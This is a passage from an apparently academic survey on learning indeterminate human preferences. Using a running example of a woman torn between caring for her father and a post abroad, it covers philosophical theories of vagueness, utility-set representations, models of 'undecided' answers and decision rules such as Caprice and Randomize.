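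Williams replies that Jack is untroubled only because nothing depends on his answer. To test this, he describes a case with high stakes where the difficulty comes from indeterminacy alone. Alpha is about to enter a machine that will scramble her mind and body so thoroughly that no fact settles whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still her. A broker offers Alpha a holiday now if Omega does hard labour later. If they are the same person, this is an ordinary bargain. If they are not, Alpha is forcing someone else to do hard labour for her holiday. Tossing a coin would seem callous, and Alpha could reasonably go on worrying. Williams quotes Tom Dougherty, who also thinks a person's anxiety should not disappear when they learn that a moral question has no determinate answer.

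According to Williams, accepting the deal is worrying because it commits Alpha to the judgement that she is Omega, although she has no grounds for it. Someone else in her position could use the same method and reach the opposite judgement. Alpha must regard that person as mistaken, so she must admit that her own method produces mistakes. People who think they reached a belief unreliably are tempted to reconsider it, and this troubles them more when more depends on the belief.

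Chang answers in her later chapter that the remainder is a fact about the question, which stays open however the person feels, and that it does not require high stakes. For example, a teacher who must decide which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful cannot settle the matter just by declaring Timmy's better than Tommy's.

The finger paintings are a problem for Williams because, on his explanation, the worry should fade when little depends on the answer. But a defender of vagueness can question Chang's contrast. When Jack puts Herbert in the bald pile, Herbert remains a borderline case in the ordinary sense of "bald". The sorting seems final because nobody cares whether Herbert is bald in that sense. Ana does care what her own values support, and declaring an answer does not change them. On this reading, an arbitrary decision leaves the original question open in both cases,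 so resolutional remainder does not favour parity over vagueness.

Chang and Williams agree on the most important point for value learning. If a developer sets Ana's weight at 0.55 because the software needs a number, that number is arbitrary and does not show which option she values more.

### Commitments and changes of mind

Chang also thinks that people can respond to parity by committing to an option. If Ana commits herself to caring for her father, the commitment gives her a new reason to stay, which may make staying better for her than even the improved post. She could instead "drift", choosing an option for some existing reason without committing herself to it. A system that observed only that she had stayed could not distinguish commitment from drift. Commitment would give it something new to learn about her values, whereas drift would leave her preference as unsettled as before.

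Broome accepts that commitments may create values but points out that commitments do not always end a conflict. Ana, for example, could commit to both her father and her profession.

The two also differ on changes of mind. Suppose Ana turns down the improved post on Monday in order to stay, then accepts the original post on Thursday. Staying is at least as good as the improved post only if her weight on care is about 0.505 or higher, and the original post is at least as good as staying only if that weight is 0.5 or lower, so no single weight supports both choices. Broome concludes that one of the choices was definitely a mistake, although it may be indeterminate which. Williams likewise thinks that at least one admissible weighting should fit all of a person's choices.

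Chang regards this as a reason to reject the vagueness account. People change direction in life, sometimes with some loss, and she thinks hard choices are the points where they can do so rationally. If she is right, a system should not count Ana's two choices as evidence of error. Broome's reasoning applies only if Ana's values stayed the same from Monday to Thursday, and a system would often be trying to find out whether they did.

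### Is the vagueness in language or in the world?

It can be hard to say where vagueness comes from. Williams (2008), in *Ontic vagueness and metaphysical indeterminacy*, describes a bluey-green chair that is neither definitely blue nor definitely not blue. Perhaps people's use of the word "blue" does not fix an exact boundary, or perhaps the chair either is or is not blue and nobody can tell which. Some philosophers accept a third possibility, that the world itself can be unsettled, however we describe it.

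Ana's decision raises this question about morality, because part of what she is weighing is how much she owes her father. Miriam Schoenfield's *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2015) argues that if moral facts exist independently of what people think and say, then moral vagueness is in the world. Schoenfield reaches this conclusion by ruling out explanations based on language or ignorance. Ana's case illustrates the problem with the language explanation, because she could define "obligation" precisely enough to cover her situation and still need to know whether obligations in that sense are the ones that should guide her. Chang similarly says that the difficulty with careers is how they compare, not what to call them.

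Philosophers who accept vagueness in the world often describe it using several complete and precise possible worlds, where nothing settles which is actual. Ana's correct weight might be 0.4 in one of these worlds and 0.7 in another. A system would end up with the same set of weights that supervaluation gives, but for a different reason.

Schoenfield's argument does not carry over directly to preferences. Ana's preferences depend on her own attitudes, whereas some philosophers believe moral facts are independent of what people think. Something similar may still be true of preferences, though. If Ana's attitudes do not determine a weight, then Ana herself is unsettled, and a designer could not solve the problem by defining "prefer" more carefully.

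Dougherty suggests that social conventions can settle questions that morality leaves indeterminate. Everyone in Ana's family might accept that children come home when a parent is seriously ill. That custom could rule out the lower weights on care and make staying definitely right for her. Chang replies that such conventions are external to the comparison and do not show how the two options compare in themselves. For a system that tries to learn Ana's own values, a family custom is relevant only as far as she accepts it.

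Constantinescu defends the vagueness account by suggesting that vague questions about values behave differently from other vague questions. That would explain why people can settle who counts as bald by decree but cannot settle a choice of career that way. Chang answers that the difference then needs explaining, and that "vagueness" may no longer be a useful name for something that more precise wording cannot resolve. Williams's account of the stakes is one attempt to explain the difference.

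### Unsettled edges

If no fact makes 0.55 Ana's correct weight, it is hard to see what fact could make 0.3 admissible and 0.299 inadmissible. The limits of her range may be as unsettled as the choice of a weight within it. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. It can be indeterminate which option is better, and also whether that is indeterminate.

Suppose her lower limit could reasonably be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.33, and her upper limit anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. Posts abroad then fall into five groups when she compares them with staying.

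| Vocation score of the post | Comparison with staying |
|---|---|
| Below 3.7 | definitely worse |
| 3.7 to 4.9 | unsettled whether it is worse or the comparison is indeterminate |
| 4.9 to 31.7 | indeterminate wherever the limits lie |
| 31.7 to 52.5 | unsettled whether it is better or the comparison is indeterminate |
| Above 52.5 | definitely better |

This does not remove the problem, because 0.27 and 0.84 are exact numbers too. We could replace each with a range, but the range would also need limits. The same difficulty arises for incomparability and parity, as in Elson's zone with fuzzy edges. Epistemicists avoid it because they believe that every boundary is exact and that people do not know where it is.

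The regress matters much less for some decisions than for others. The original post has a vocation score of 10, which is far from both edges, so Ana's choice remains indeterminate on any reasonable limits. If an offer scored 40, the verdict would depend on the exact limit. A system that used 0.78 as the upper limit would classify the post as definitely better, while one that used 0.82 would classify Ana as torn. A designer who has to store exact limits can check whether a slight change in them changes the verdict, and treat the verdict as unreliable if it does.

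### Theories of vagueness in AI design

Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz apply these theories to AI in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They argue that disputes about what makes an AI system safe or ethical often involve vagueness, and that developers respond according to where they think the vagueness comes from. Developers who reason like epistemicists assume that a correct objective exists and look for it with more data or better models. Those who attribute the vagueness to language try to work out what a word such as "safe" means to the people in a particular setting. Those who accept incomparability expect some conflicts to remain however they specify the system.

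Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz conclude that mathematics alone cannot resolve this vagueness. They want developers to identify the value judgements they make at each stage of building a system, and to give the people it affects ways to object. They are mainly concerned with disagreements between groups, but a system with a single user also contains such judgements. In Ana's case, someone decided to describe her choice with two scores, for care and vocation. She might say that this leaves out her wish not to become like her brother, who never left home. She would need a way to tell the system so before it tried to estimate each score's weight.

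## Representing and learning an indeterminate preference

If no fact settles how Ana weighs care against vocation, a system can keep every admissible weighting instead of choosing one for her. Each weighting gives a utility function, and the system ranks one option above another only when all the functions agree. The set of functions is a precise mathematical representation of her indeterminate preference. A system can learn that preference much faster if Ana can answer "undecided".

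### A set of utility functions

Let U be the set of utility functions. The rule is

x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

Ana strictly prefers x to y if every function gives x at least as high a value as y and at least one gives x a higher value. Two options are equal only if every function gives them the same value. If some functions give x the higher value and others give y the higher value, her preference has a gap.

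| Comparison | Values at weight 0.3 | Values at weight 0.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying and the original post | 3 and 7 | 8 and 2 | no ranking |
| Improved post and original post | 7.14 and 7 | 2.04 and 2 | improved post preferred |
| Staying and a post with a vocation score of 4 | 3 and 2.8 | 8 and 0.8 | staying preferred |
| Staying and a post with a vocation score of 50 | 3 and 35 | 8 and 10 | post preferred |

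The system needs only the two functions at the ends of Ana's range. At any weight within the range, the gap between two options' scores is a weighted average of the gaps at the ends, so an option that scores higher at both ends also scores higher at every weight between them.

Robert Aumann began this line of work in 1962. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Karni and Vierø, *Comparative Incompleteness*, 2022). Aumann showed that without completeness there is still a single utility function that gives x a higher value than y whenever the person prefers x to y. But it also ranks options that the person does not rank. For Ana, the function with a weight of 0.55 correctly puts the improved post above the original, but it also puts staying above going, and the function doesn't show which of these rankings is hers.

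A set of functions avoids this problem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that some set represents a person's preferences over lotteries exactly if four conditions hold:

- The possible outcomes form a compact metric space. Any finite list of outcomes qualifies, and so do all sums of money between two fixed limits.
- The preference is transitive, and every lottery is at least as good as itself.
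- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change how they rank. If Ana prefers the improved post to the original, she also prefers a coin flip between the improved post and staying to a coin flip between the original post and staying.
- The preference is continuous. If each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same is true of the lotteries that the two sequences approach.

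These are essentially the standard axioms of expected utility theory without completeness. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* examines how far the result extends to more general options, and finds that a standard continuity condition is not always enough when the options vary in uncountably many dimensions. This limitation does not affect a system with a finite list of outcomes.

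The set is unique only in a limited sense. We could describe Ana with two functions or with all the functions between them, and we could multiply any function by a positive number or add a constant to it, without changing which options she prefers. Two sets represent the same preference exactly when multiplying their functions by positive numbers, adding constants, adding functions together and taking limits expands both into the same larger set. If Ana can compare staying with posts of every quality, every set that represents her has the same extreme weights, 0.3 and 0.8.

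### What changes without probabilities

A random utility model also contains a set of utility functions, but assigns each one a probability. Without the probabilities, a system cannot predict that she will say "stay" 60% of the time or calculate the average value of an option.

In return, several earlier problems disappear. Asking Ana mostly on days when she is thinking about her career changes her most frequent answer but not her range of weights. Unanimity also doesn't require the exchange rate between her moods that averaging over them did.

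Some of the differences that choice frequencies cannot reveal no longer matter when the target is an incomplete preference. The matched and crossed accounts of how Ana ranks four options leave the same two pairs unranked, staying versus the post and the weekend visits versus the remote contract, so they give the same incomplete preference between those options.

The main disadvantage is that rare weights count as much as common ones. If Ana uses a weight on one day in a hundred, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in 100 days of answers, yet including it could turn a firm preference into a gap. A single careless answer could have the same effect. The system therefore still needs probabilities to describe its uncertainty about where her range ends. It might be 90% confident that her lower limit is between 0.27 and 0.33 without assigning probabilities to the weights inside the range.

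### Finding the limits of the range

Suppose Ana considers her whole range of weights each time she answers, and says "undecided" whenever some of them favor staying and others favor the post. A system can then find the limits of her range by varying the post's vocation score k, because staying beats the post only when the weight is above k/(10 + k).

1. The system asks about the original post, for which the threshold is 0.5. Ana is undecided, so her range extends to both sides of 0.5.
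2. It asks about a post that scores 3.3, for which the threshold is 0.25. She says "stay", so her lower limit is above 0.25.
3. It asks about a post that scores 6, for which the threshold is 0.375. She is undecided, so her lower limit is between 0.25 and 0.375.

Each further question halves the remaining interval. Eleven questions, one at the start and five for each limit, locate both limits to within 0.016 if Ana makes no errors.

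The Ana whose weight shifts from day to day would never answer "undecided", because on any given day she has a definite preference. A system would have to measure her weight on many separate days and use the lowest and highest values as its estimate of her range. If her weight is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the estimate would cover 80% of its width on average after nine days and 90% after 19. This method underestimates the range unless errors widen the estimate.

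Karni and Vierø measure how incomplete a preference is by the width of the gap. For a lottery, the gap runs from the highest sure payment that the person ranks below the lottery to the lowest that she ranks above it. For Ana, the corresponding gap is the range of vocation scores from 4.3 to 40. They measure incomplete beliefs separately, by the range of stated odds that a person cannot rank against a bet on an uncertain event. If Ana knew all the facts, the first range would still be wide, but the second would not.

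Karni and Vierø also define indifference in a way that a system could test. Two options are equal if everything the person prefers to one she also prefers to the other. The small-improvement test is one way to apply this definition. They also propose payment schemes that reward people for reporting the gap honestly. These schemes need prizes that an experimenter can hand out, so they would work better for lotteries than for a choice about a father's care.

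### Models of ties and indecision

The simplest way to learn from "undecided" is to treat it as a tie. Statisticians added ties to the Bradley–Terry model in the 1960s and 1970s. Roger Davidson's 1970 version, which Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) extend in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, gives a score gap of δ the following probabilities:

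- P(first) = e^(δ/2)/D
- P(second) = e^(−δ/2)/D
- P(tie) = ν/D

Here D is the sum of the three numerators, and ν sets how readily the person declares a tie. A tie is most likely when the two scores are equal and becomes less likely as the gap grows.

This works for indifference but not for Ana. Suppose she usually answers "undecided" when comparing staying with any post that scores between 4.3 and 40, and usually picks the better of any two posts. Under Davidson's formulas, a score gap that usually produces a preference must be larger than one that usually produces a tie. So any two of these posts must differ in score by more than either differs from staying. At most two posts can satisfy this, one scoring above staying and the other below, but Ana is undecided about far more than two.

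In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether people's undecided answers are ties. In a pilot study, participants answered 15 questions about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents. One group of 62 people could choose to flip a coin instead, and another group of 60 had to pick a patient.

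The first group chose the coin in 30% of answers. When they picked a patient, they chose the less popular one 11% of the time, compared with 17% in the group that had to choose. Neither dropping the coin answers nor splitting them equally between the patients reproduces that 17%, since an equal split would give the less popular patient 23%. If the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin picked the less popular patient about 29% of the time when forced. This shows they were not choosing at random between patients they valued equally. But they may have slightly preferred one patient and thought the difference too small to act on, rather than being conflicted.

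The researchers then compared five explanations of indecision. In each model, a person scores every possible answer, adds independent Gumbel noise to each score and picks the answer with the highest total. The threshold λ differs between people. A new group of 132 people each answered 40 questions, with the coin flip available. The researchers excluded 26 who never used it, fitted the models to half of each remaining person's answers and tested them on the other half.

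| The person is undecided when | Score for choosing A | Score for "undecided" | Best model for |
|---|---|---|---|
| the options are close in value | A's value minus B's | λ | 27% |
| the options are far apart in value | A's value minus B's | twice the gap, minus λ | 10% |
| neither option is good enough | A's value | λ | 8% |
| both options are good | A's value | twice the lower value, minus λ | 21% |
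| neither option is better on every feature | A's smallest advantage on any feature | λ | 0% |

For the remaining 34%, the best fit was a neural network, a standard logit model or random answering. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that no single model describes everyone, so the same answer can mean different things from different people.

The model of conflict, in the last row, was not the best fit for anyone, but it is an extreme version of conflict. It ranks one option above another only when the first is better in every respect, which amounts to treating every weight from 0 to 1 as admissible. Under that rule, Ana would be undecided between staying and even the best post imaginable. A narrower range of weights might have fitted better, but the study did not test one.

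The wording of the option not to choose also matters. When people had to give a kidney to one of two patients who differed only in whether they had three or four drinks a week, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. They may have done so because they thought one drink was an unfair reason to deny someone a kidney, rather than because they felt conflicted, so "I cannot decide" would be a better option for detecting conflict.

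### Separate thresholds for indifference and conflict

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who has several priorities, each with its own complete ranking and a weight. When she compares two options, she adds up the weighted evidence for each one separately. Let s⁺ be the evidence for the first option and s⁻ the evidence for the second. Her state depends on two thresholds:

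- She is indifferent if the total evidence, s⁺ + s⁻, is below τᵣ.
- She is conflicted if the total is high enough but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is less than τₖ times the total.
- Otherwise she prefers the option with more evidence.

We can apply this to Ana by dividing her scores by 20, so that they fall between 0 and 1, and giving care a weight of 0.57. The evidence for staying over the original post is then 0.57 × 0.5, or 0.285, and the evidence for going is 0.215. The total is 0.5 and the difference is 0.07, so she is conflicted if both thresholds are 0.25. When the improved post is compared with the original, the total evidence is only 0.0043, so she is indifferent under the same thresholds. The indifference threshold must be close to zero for the model to reproduce an Ana who always takes the better post.

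With an indifference threshold of exactly zero, this model is a special case of a set of utility functions. The person prefers the first option when

(1 − τₖ)s⁺ ≥ (1 + τₖ)s⁻

The left side minus the right side is the lowest net evidence possible when each priority's weight is multiplied by its own factor between 1 − τₖ and 1 + τₖ. She therefore prefers an option exactly when every such reweighting favours it. Ana's range from 0.3 to 0.8 corresponds to a central weight of about 0.57 and a conflict threshold of about 0.51, which give the same limits as before, vocation scores of 4.3 and 40.

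This equivalence no longer holds if the indifference threshold is positive. Ana could be indifferent at every step of a long series of small improvements and still clearly prefer the last post to the first, which no set of utility functions allows. If both thresholds are zero, indecision is impossible, and with the usual noise the model becomes Bradley–Terry.

### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si simulated people who must choose even when they are indifferent or conflicted. Each simulated person had five priorities, one for each feature of the candidates for a scarce resource. The learner assumed a Bradley–Terry model, picked the most informative questions it could find and continued until its estimates settled. The researchers set both thresholds to 0.25 and repeated the simulation with 40 random sets of weights.

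When undecided people answered exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts, the learner recovered their weights almost perfectly. When they resolved their indecision in one of three other ways, the errors in the weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error.

| What people do when undecided | Average loss from the system's choices | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
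| Follow their most important priority that favours one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are shares of the typical gap in value between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case losses are shares of the largest possible gap. People who followed their most important priority led the learner to overestimate that priority's weight in 38 of 40 runs, and those who favoured candidates like themselves shifted the weights towards their own features in 35 of 40.

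The average losses are small because most choices are not close, so roughly correct weights still pick a good option. The worst-case figures matter more for someone like Ana, who makes one large decision that depends on the weights. The simulations do not show which of the three behaviours is common, but the kidney pilot suggests that real undecided people do not simply choose at random when forced to decide.

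### What "undecided" adds

The same researchers then let the simulated people report their indecision. They compared a learner that used these reports with one that discarded them, and with an idealised benchmark in which people were never undecided and always answered as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The table shows the results with both thresholds at 0.4. The error in the weights can be at most 2.

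| Learner | Error in weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Uses "undecided" answers | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Idealised forced choices | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discards "undecided" answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The learner that used the reports brought its error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is a realistic number to ask one person. Asking people whether they were indifferent or conflicted, instead of just undecided, barely changed the speed of learning, but the distinction still matters for what the system should do. The idealised forced choices did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about almost everything.

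An undecided answer helps because it gives both a lower and an upper bound on the weight. When Ana compares the original post with staying, "undecided" places her central weight between 0.3 and 0.7 if her conflict threshold is 0.4, and between 0.45 and 0.55 if it is 0.1. A forced answer of "stay" suggests only that the weight is probably above 0.5. Liu and colleagues added ties to reward learning for language models and, as Flanigan and Si note, also found that ignoring ties makes learning worse.

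The errors in these simulations measure the distance from one central set of weights, and the losses assume that those weights determine the best choice. Flanigan and Si do not claim that people most prefer whatever those weights favour. If a system kept only Ana's central weight of 0.57, it would again have a single utility function that favours staying. To represent that she is torn, it would also have to keep her conflict threshold. In the simulations, the learner could estimate both thresholds along with the weights almost as quickly as when it knew the thresholds in advance.

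### Whether people report indecision accurately

As evidence that people could give such reports, the researchers examined 20 interviews from an earlier study by Keswani and colleagues. Each interviewee talked through three choices between kidney patients. The researchers and a language model separately looked for five signs of indecision: saying the choice was hard, changing one's mind, going back and forth, hedging, and discomfort at having to choose. Eighteen interviewees showed at least one sign, including one who said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eight showed signs in at least two of their three choices.

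Hedges such as "I think maybe" are common in ordinary speech, so 18 out of 20 probably overstates how many people were torn. The signs also do not distinguish a conflict of values from missing information. The interviews make it plausible that people can report indecision, but do not test how accurate those reports would be.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that their simulated people report their states accurately, apart from some noise. Real people might overuse "undecided" to avoid the effort of choosing. If Ana did this, the system would overestimate her range. Charging for an undecided answer, as in the headset experiments, would discourage laziness, but it might also push people who are really torn into choosing. Flanigan and Si add that the gains may be smaller if the system asks random questions, because it would collect fewer of the informative undecided answers.

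### Priorities that single comparisons miss

Letting people answer "undecided" does not help if the question leaves out what they care about. Suppose Ana has stayed and mainly wants to spend one of the next two weekends with her father and the other on her own project. If the system asks only about the first weekend, her answer depends on what she will do on the second. She would rather visit her father first if she will spend the second weekend on her project, and work on the project first if she will visit him later. These two cases cancel out, so her wish for balance does not affect her answer.

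Flanigan and Si prove that a system cannot learn priorities of this kind from comparisons of single decisions, however many questions it asks. If Ana also had a slight preference for visits, the system would detect only that and schedule a visit on both weekends, which is nearly the worst schedule for someone who mainly wants balance. The system could learn that she wants balance by asking her to compare whole schedules. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words and then using comparisons to estimate the weights, but they have not tested this.

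### Learning the objectives as well as the weights

In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the system is given the features that matter and only has to learn their weights. Drago and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the system must also learn the objectives from people's answers. People compare two sequences of actions and can say that the first is better, the second is better, the two are equal or the two are incomparable. Developers often discard "incomparable" answers.

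Their model has a fixed number of objectives, d. Let δ be the list of gaps between the two options on those objectives. The four answers have the following scores, and the probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score:

- First better: half the sum of the gaps
- Second better: minus half the sum of the gaps
- Equal: α
- Incomparable: γ√d times the standard deviation of the gaps, plus β

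Staying beats the original post by 10 on care and loses by 10 on vocation. These differences sum to 0 and have a standard deviation of 10, so "incomparable" is the most likely answer unless γ is very small. When two objectives favor different options, this model's conflict rule is nearly the same as Flanigan and Si's. Ignoring α, β and the noise, "incomparable" is the most likely answer when the net gap is less than √2γ times the total gap. With one objective and no incomparable answers, the model reduces to Davidson's model of ties.

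Learning provably becomes harder for any reasonable model with two or more objectives. Bradley–Terry training is easy partly because its loss is convex in the score gap, like a bowl with a single lowest point. A person is likely to answer "incomparable" when the first option is far better on care and far worse on vocation, or the reverse, but not when the two options are equal. The loss can therefore have two low points, and training may end up in the wrong one. The resulting error bound grows with the share of incomparable answers, so the guarantee is weakest for the most conflicted people. For two objectives, an efficient method can find the best fit.

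Even perfect training would not fully identify a person's objectives. The answers always determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also determine how the options conflict, but not the scale of the conflict or which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. If Ana weighed care, vocation and money, the system could learn which options were hard for her to compare without learning what the conflict was about.

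This is consistent with the uniqueness result of Dubra and colleagues, because their theorem uses the person's complete pattern of rankings and gaps, whereas this model uses only the sum and spread of the objectives. A different model might recover more from the same answers. Asking Ana what she cares about would also help and would be much easier.

### Language models that rarely hesitate

A system that collects undecided answers may also need to express indecision when it represents someone. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 14 of the kidney choices that people had faced to language models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. When required to pick a patient, people chose the less popular one 17% of the time and the models 0.2% to 6% of the time.

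Adding an option to flip a coin changed little. The models rarely chose it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most, did so much less often than people. The models also seldom chose the other options the researchers tried, which were "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". These models are several generations old, so current ones may behave differently. If they don't, researchers who use language models in place of human respondents will collect data that lacks most of the indecision people show.

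Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were coin flips. The most accurate, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 45% of people's answers to 66%. All four began to express indecision, but more than 60% of their undecided answers came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided.

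Part of this failure may come from the training data. The researchers pooled the decisions of 132 people, and the models were given information about the two patients but not about who was choosing. Since different people hesitate over different cases, even a perfect model of the group would often be wrong about an individual. A system meant to represent Ana's indecision would need to learn from her own undecided answers.

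## Acting on an indeterminate preference

A system that keeps Ana's range of weights on care, from 0.3 to 0.8, can make many decisions for her without asking. But some of those weights favor staying and others favor the original post, and the offer expires on Friday. The system needs either another rule for choosing or a way to leave the decision to Ana.

### Caprice and Randomize

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) develops two such rules using another version of the case in which no fact settles whether Alpha survives the machine as Omega. The broker offers Alpha an investment. If she puts in about $100 that she would otherwise spend on a party, Omega will receive thousands. Alpha cares only about what happens to her. Williams scores her life up to the machine at −100, then adds 100 if she survives, another 100 if she survives and gets the money, and 10 for the party.

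| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha a 50% chance of survival, she could average the outcomes in each row. Investing would be worth 0 and rejecting −40, so she should invest. But Alpha knows everything that will happen physically, and no fact settles whether she survives, so she has no probability to use in the average.

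The rule Caprice, which Williams takes from Brian Weatherson, permits Alpha to choose any option that is best on at least one admissible way of settling the question. She may therefore invest or reject, and Ana may stay or go.

Williams thinks that if Alpha faced this choice many times, with her memory erased in between, she should sometimes invest and sometimes reject, because always investing would mean treating Omega as herself and always rejecting would mean treating Omega as a stranger. Caprice permits her to vary her choice but does not require it. Williams therefore adds a second rule, Randomize, under which she chooses each option with a probability equal to the share of admissible interpretations on which it is best.

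For Ana, Randomize gives staying a 60% chance if every weight in her range counts equally. This resembles probability matching, except that the probabilities come from her admissible weights rather than from how often she gives each answer. But a range of weights does not determine these probabilities. We could equally well describe Ana by her exchange rate, the number of vocation points that one point of care is worth to her. It runs from about 0.43 to 4, and staying is better whenever it is above 1. If every exchange rate counts equally, the chance of staying rises to 84%. Nothing about Ana favours one way of counting over the other, so Randomize requires information that her preference does not contain.

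Williams also distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to flip a coin. Suppose the broker offers Alpha a bonus of 1 for deciding by coin flip. The flip is worth 56 if she is Omega and −94 if she is not. In each case, either investing or rejecting is worth more than the flip, so Caprice forbids it. A person who chooses at random still chooses to invest or to reject, whereas someone who flips a coin is trying to remain neutral. Ana's case is nearly the same. A coin flip between staying and going is worth 5 at every weight. At any weight other than 0.5, either staying or going is worth more than the flip, and at 0.5 all three are equal.

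### Compromises and dominated options

Caprice rules out most compromises for the same reason. Suppose Ana could take a part-time post that scores 4.5 on both care and vocation. The post is worth 4.5 at every weight, and the better of staying and going is always worth at least 5, so the post is never her best option. Williams accepts this consequence. In one of his examples, a patient is on the borderline between life and death, and a doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. The cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge if the doctor merely did not know whether the patient was alive. But if no fact settles whether the patient is alive, Williams's rules forbid the cheap treatment, and the doctor must choose either the excellent treatment or none.

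*Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (Bales 2017) shows that a rule like Caprice can also permit too much. In a variant of the machine case, Alice chooses whether the person who comes out receives $20,000, receives $1, or watches Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000. Alice hates Bob, but if she has to watch, family duty makes her value his money as much as her own. If she survives, she prefers Bob's $100,000 to her $20,000, and that to $1. If she does not survive, she doesn't care whether a stranger gets $20,000 or $1, and she prefers either to enriching Bob. The $1 option therefore ties for best if she does not survive, so the rule permits it. But Alice has no reason to choose $1 over $20,000, because it is never better and might be much worse.

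Bales calls an option indeterminacy-dominated if some alternative is at least as good on every interpretation of the person's preferences and better on at least one. Under his rule Modest, an option that is best on some interpretations is permissible only if no alternative dominates it in this way.

Bales leaves open whether people may also hedge. A rule he calls Ordinal Hedging permits any option that no other option dominates, including Ana's part-time post, but it also permits some bad bargains. Suppose Bertha, who will enter the machine next week, can have $100 now, $1,000 for the person who comes out, or $50.01 for each of them. Compared with taking $100 now, splitting the money gains her two cents if she survives and costs her $49.99 if she does not, yet Ordinal Hedging permits it. Cardinal Hedging avoids this by requiring an option with the highest total value across all the interpretations.

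| Rule | Stay | Original post | Part-time post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caprice or Modest | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Randomize, counting weights equally | 60% chance | 40% chance | no chance |
| Ordinal Hedging | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Cardinal Hedging, counting weights equally | required | forbidden | forbidden |

Cardinal Hedging gives an answer except in exact ties, but only by turning Ana's range back into a single utility function with a weight of 0.55, so a designer who adopts it no longer treats her preference as indeterminate. It also needs the same unavailable information as Randomize, plus a scale for comparing points at different weights.

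### Making up one's mind

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams surveys the advice that could follow from different theories of indeterminacy. His example is a voter who said something to Mary at a drunken party that was a borderline case of promising to vote for her. The voter now prefers another candidate, Fred.

Some theories treat the voter as uncertain whether she promised, so she can weigh the probabilities as usual. These theories have trouble with choices like Ana's, because a slight improvement to one option would break a tie in expected value.

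Other theories revise logic, counting a borderline claim as neither true nor false, as both, or as true to some degree. Williams thinks the first two work best when they let the voter do either thing, but they then have difficulty explaining easy cases. Suppose you have promised to bring someone a blue object and have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. You should obviously bring the spoon. Degrees of truth handle this case well, because bringing the spoon is permissible to a higher degree. For Ana, though, measuring how permissible each option is again requires a way of counting her weights.

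Williams proposes that the voter has to make up her mind. If she decides that what she said was a promise, she forms that belief and resolves to treat similar remarks as promises in future. This commits her to more than picking one of two identical cupcakes would. Williams defends her decision by pointing out that nobody can criticise it from a neutral position. Anyone who says she voted wrongly has to take a side on whether she promised, and has no better grounds for doing so than she had. Similarly, anyone who says Ana was wrong to go must assume that her correct weight is above 0.5.

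This defence works better for Ana than for a system that acts on her behalf. Suppose the system settles the question on Friday and accepts the post, and on Saturday Ana decides that she wanted to stay. Her criticism isn't neutral, but it is her life, so taking a side doesn't weaken her complaint.

### Two swaps that leave Ana worse off

Rules that permit several options can leave a person worse off after a series of choices. Suppose Ana has accepted the improved post, gives it up on Monday in order to stay, and takes the original post on Thursday. No single weight supports both swaps, but Caprice permits each one. Ana now has the original post when she could have kept the improved one, which is better at every weight.

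If she applied Randomize separately on each day, she would make both swaps about 24% of the time. Because she always prefers the improved post to the original, a dealer could also exploit her repeatedly by charging her a small fee to restore the improvement and then offering the same two swaps again.

Williams describes a similar trap for Alpha. After she invests, the broker offers to return half her money if she cancels the contract. Cancelling is the better choice if she is not Omega, so Caprice permits it. She would end up with 5 or −95, whereas rejecting the investment at the start would have given her 10 or −90.

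**Letting earlier choices bind later ones.** Williams's fix keeps a record of the interpretations not yet ruled out. Each choice rules out the interpretations under which it was not the best option. When Ana gives up the improved post, she rules out every weight below about 0.505. Staying is better than the original post at all the remaining weights, so she must turn that post down on Thursday. The fix also works for Randomize. Her chance of staying on Monday is still 59%, but once she has chosen to stay, her chance of swapping again is zero.

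However, an earlier choice can constrain later ones too much. Suppose that last month a system had to choose between a weekend visit to Ana's father, worth 2 points of care, and a conference, worth 3 points of vocation. The visit is better only if her weight on care is above 0.6. If the system picked the visit, it would have to discard every lower weight. Staying would then be better than the post abroad at every remaining weight, so an arbitrary choice about one weekend would have decided whether she moves.

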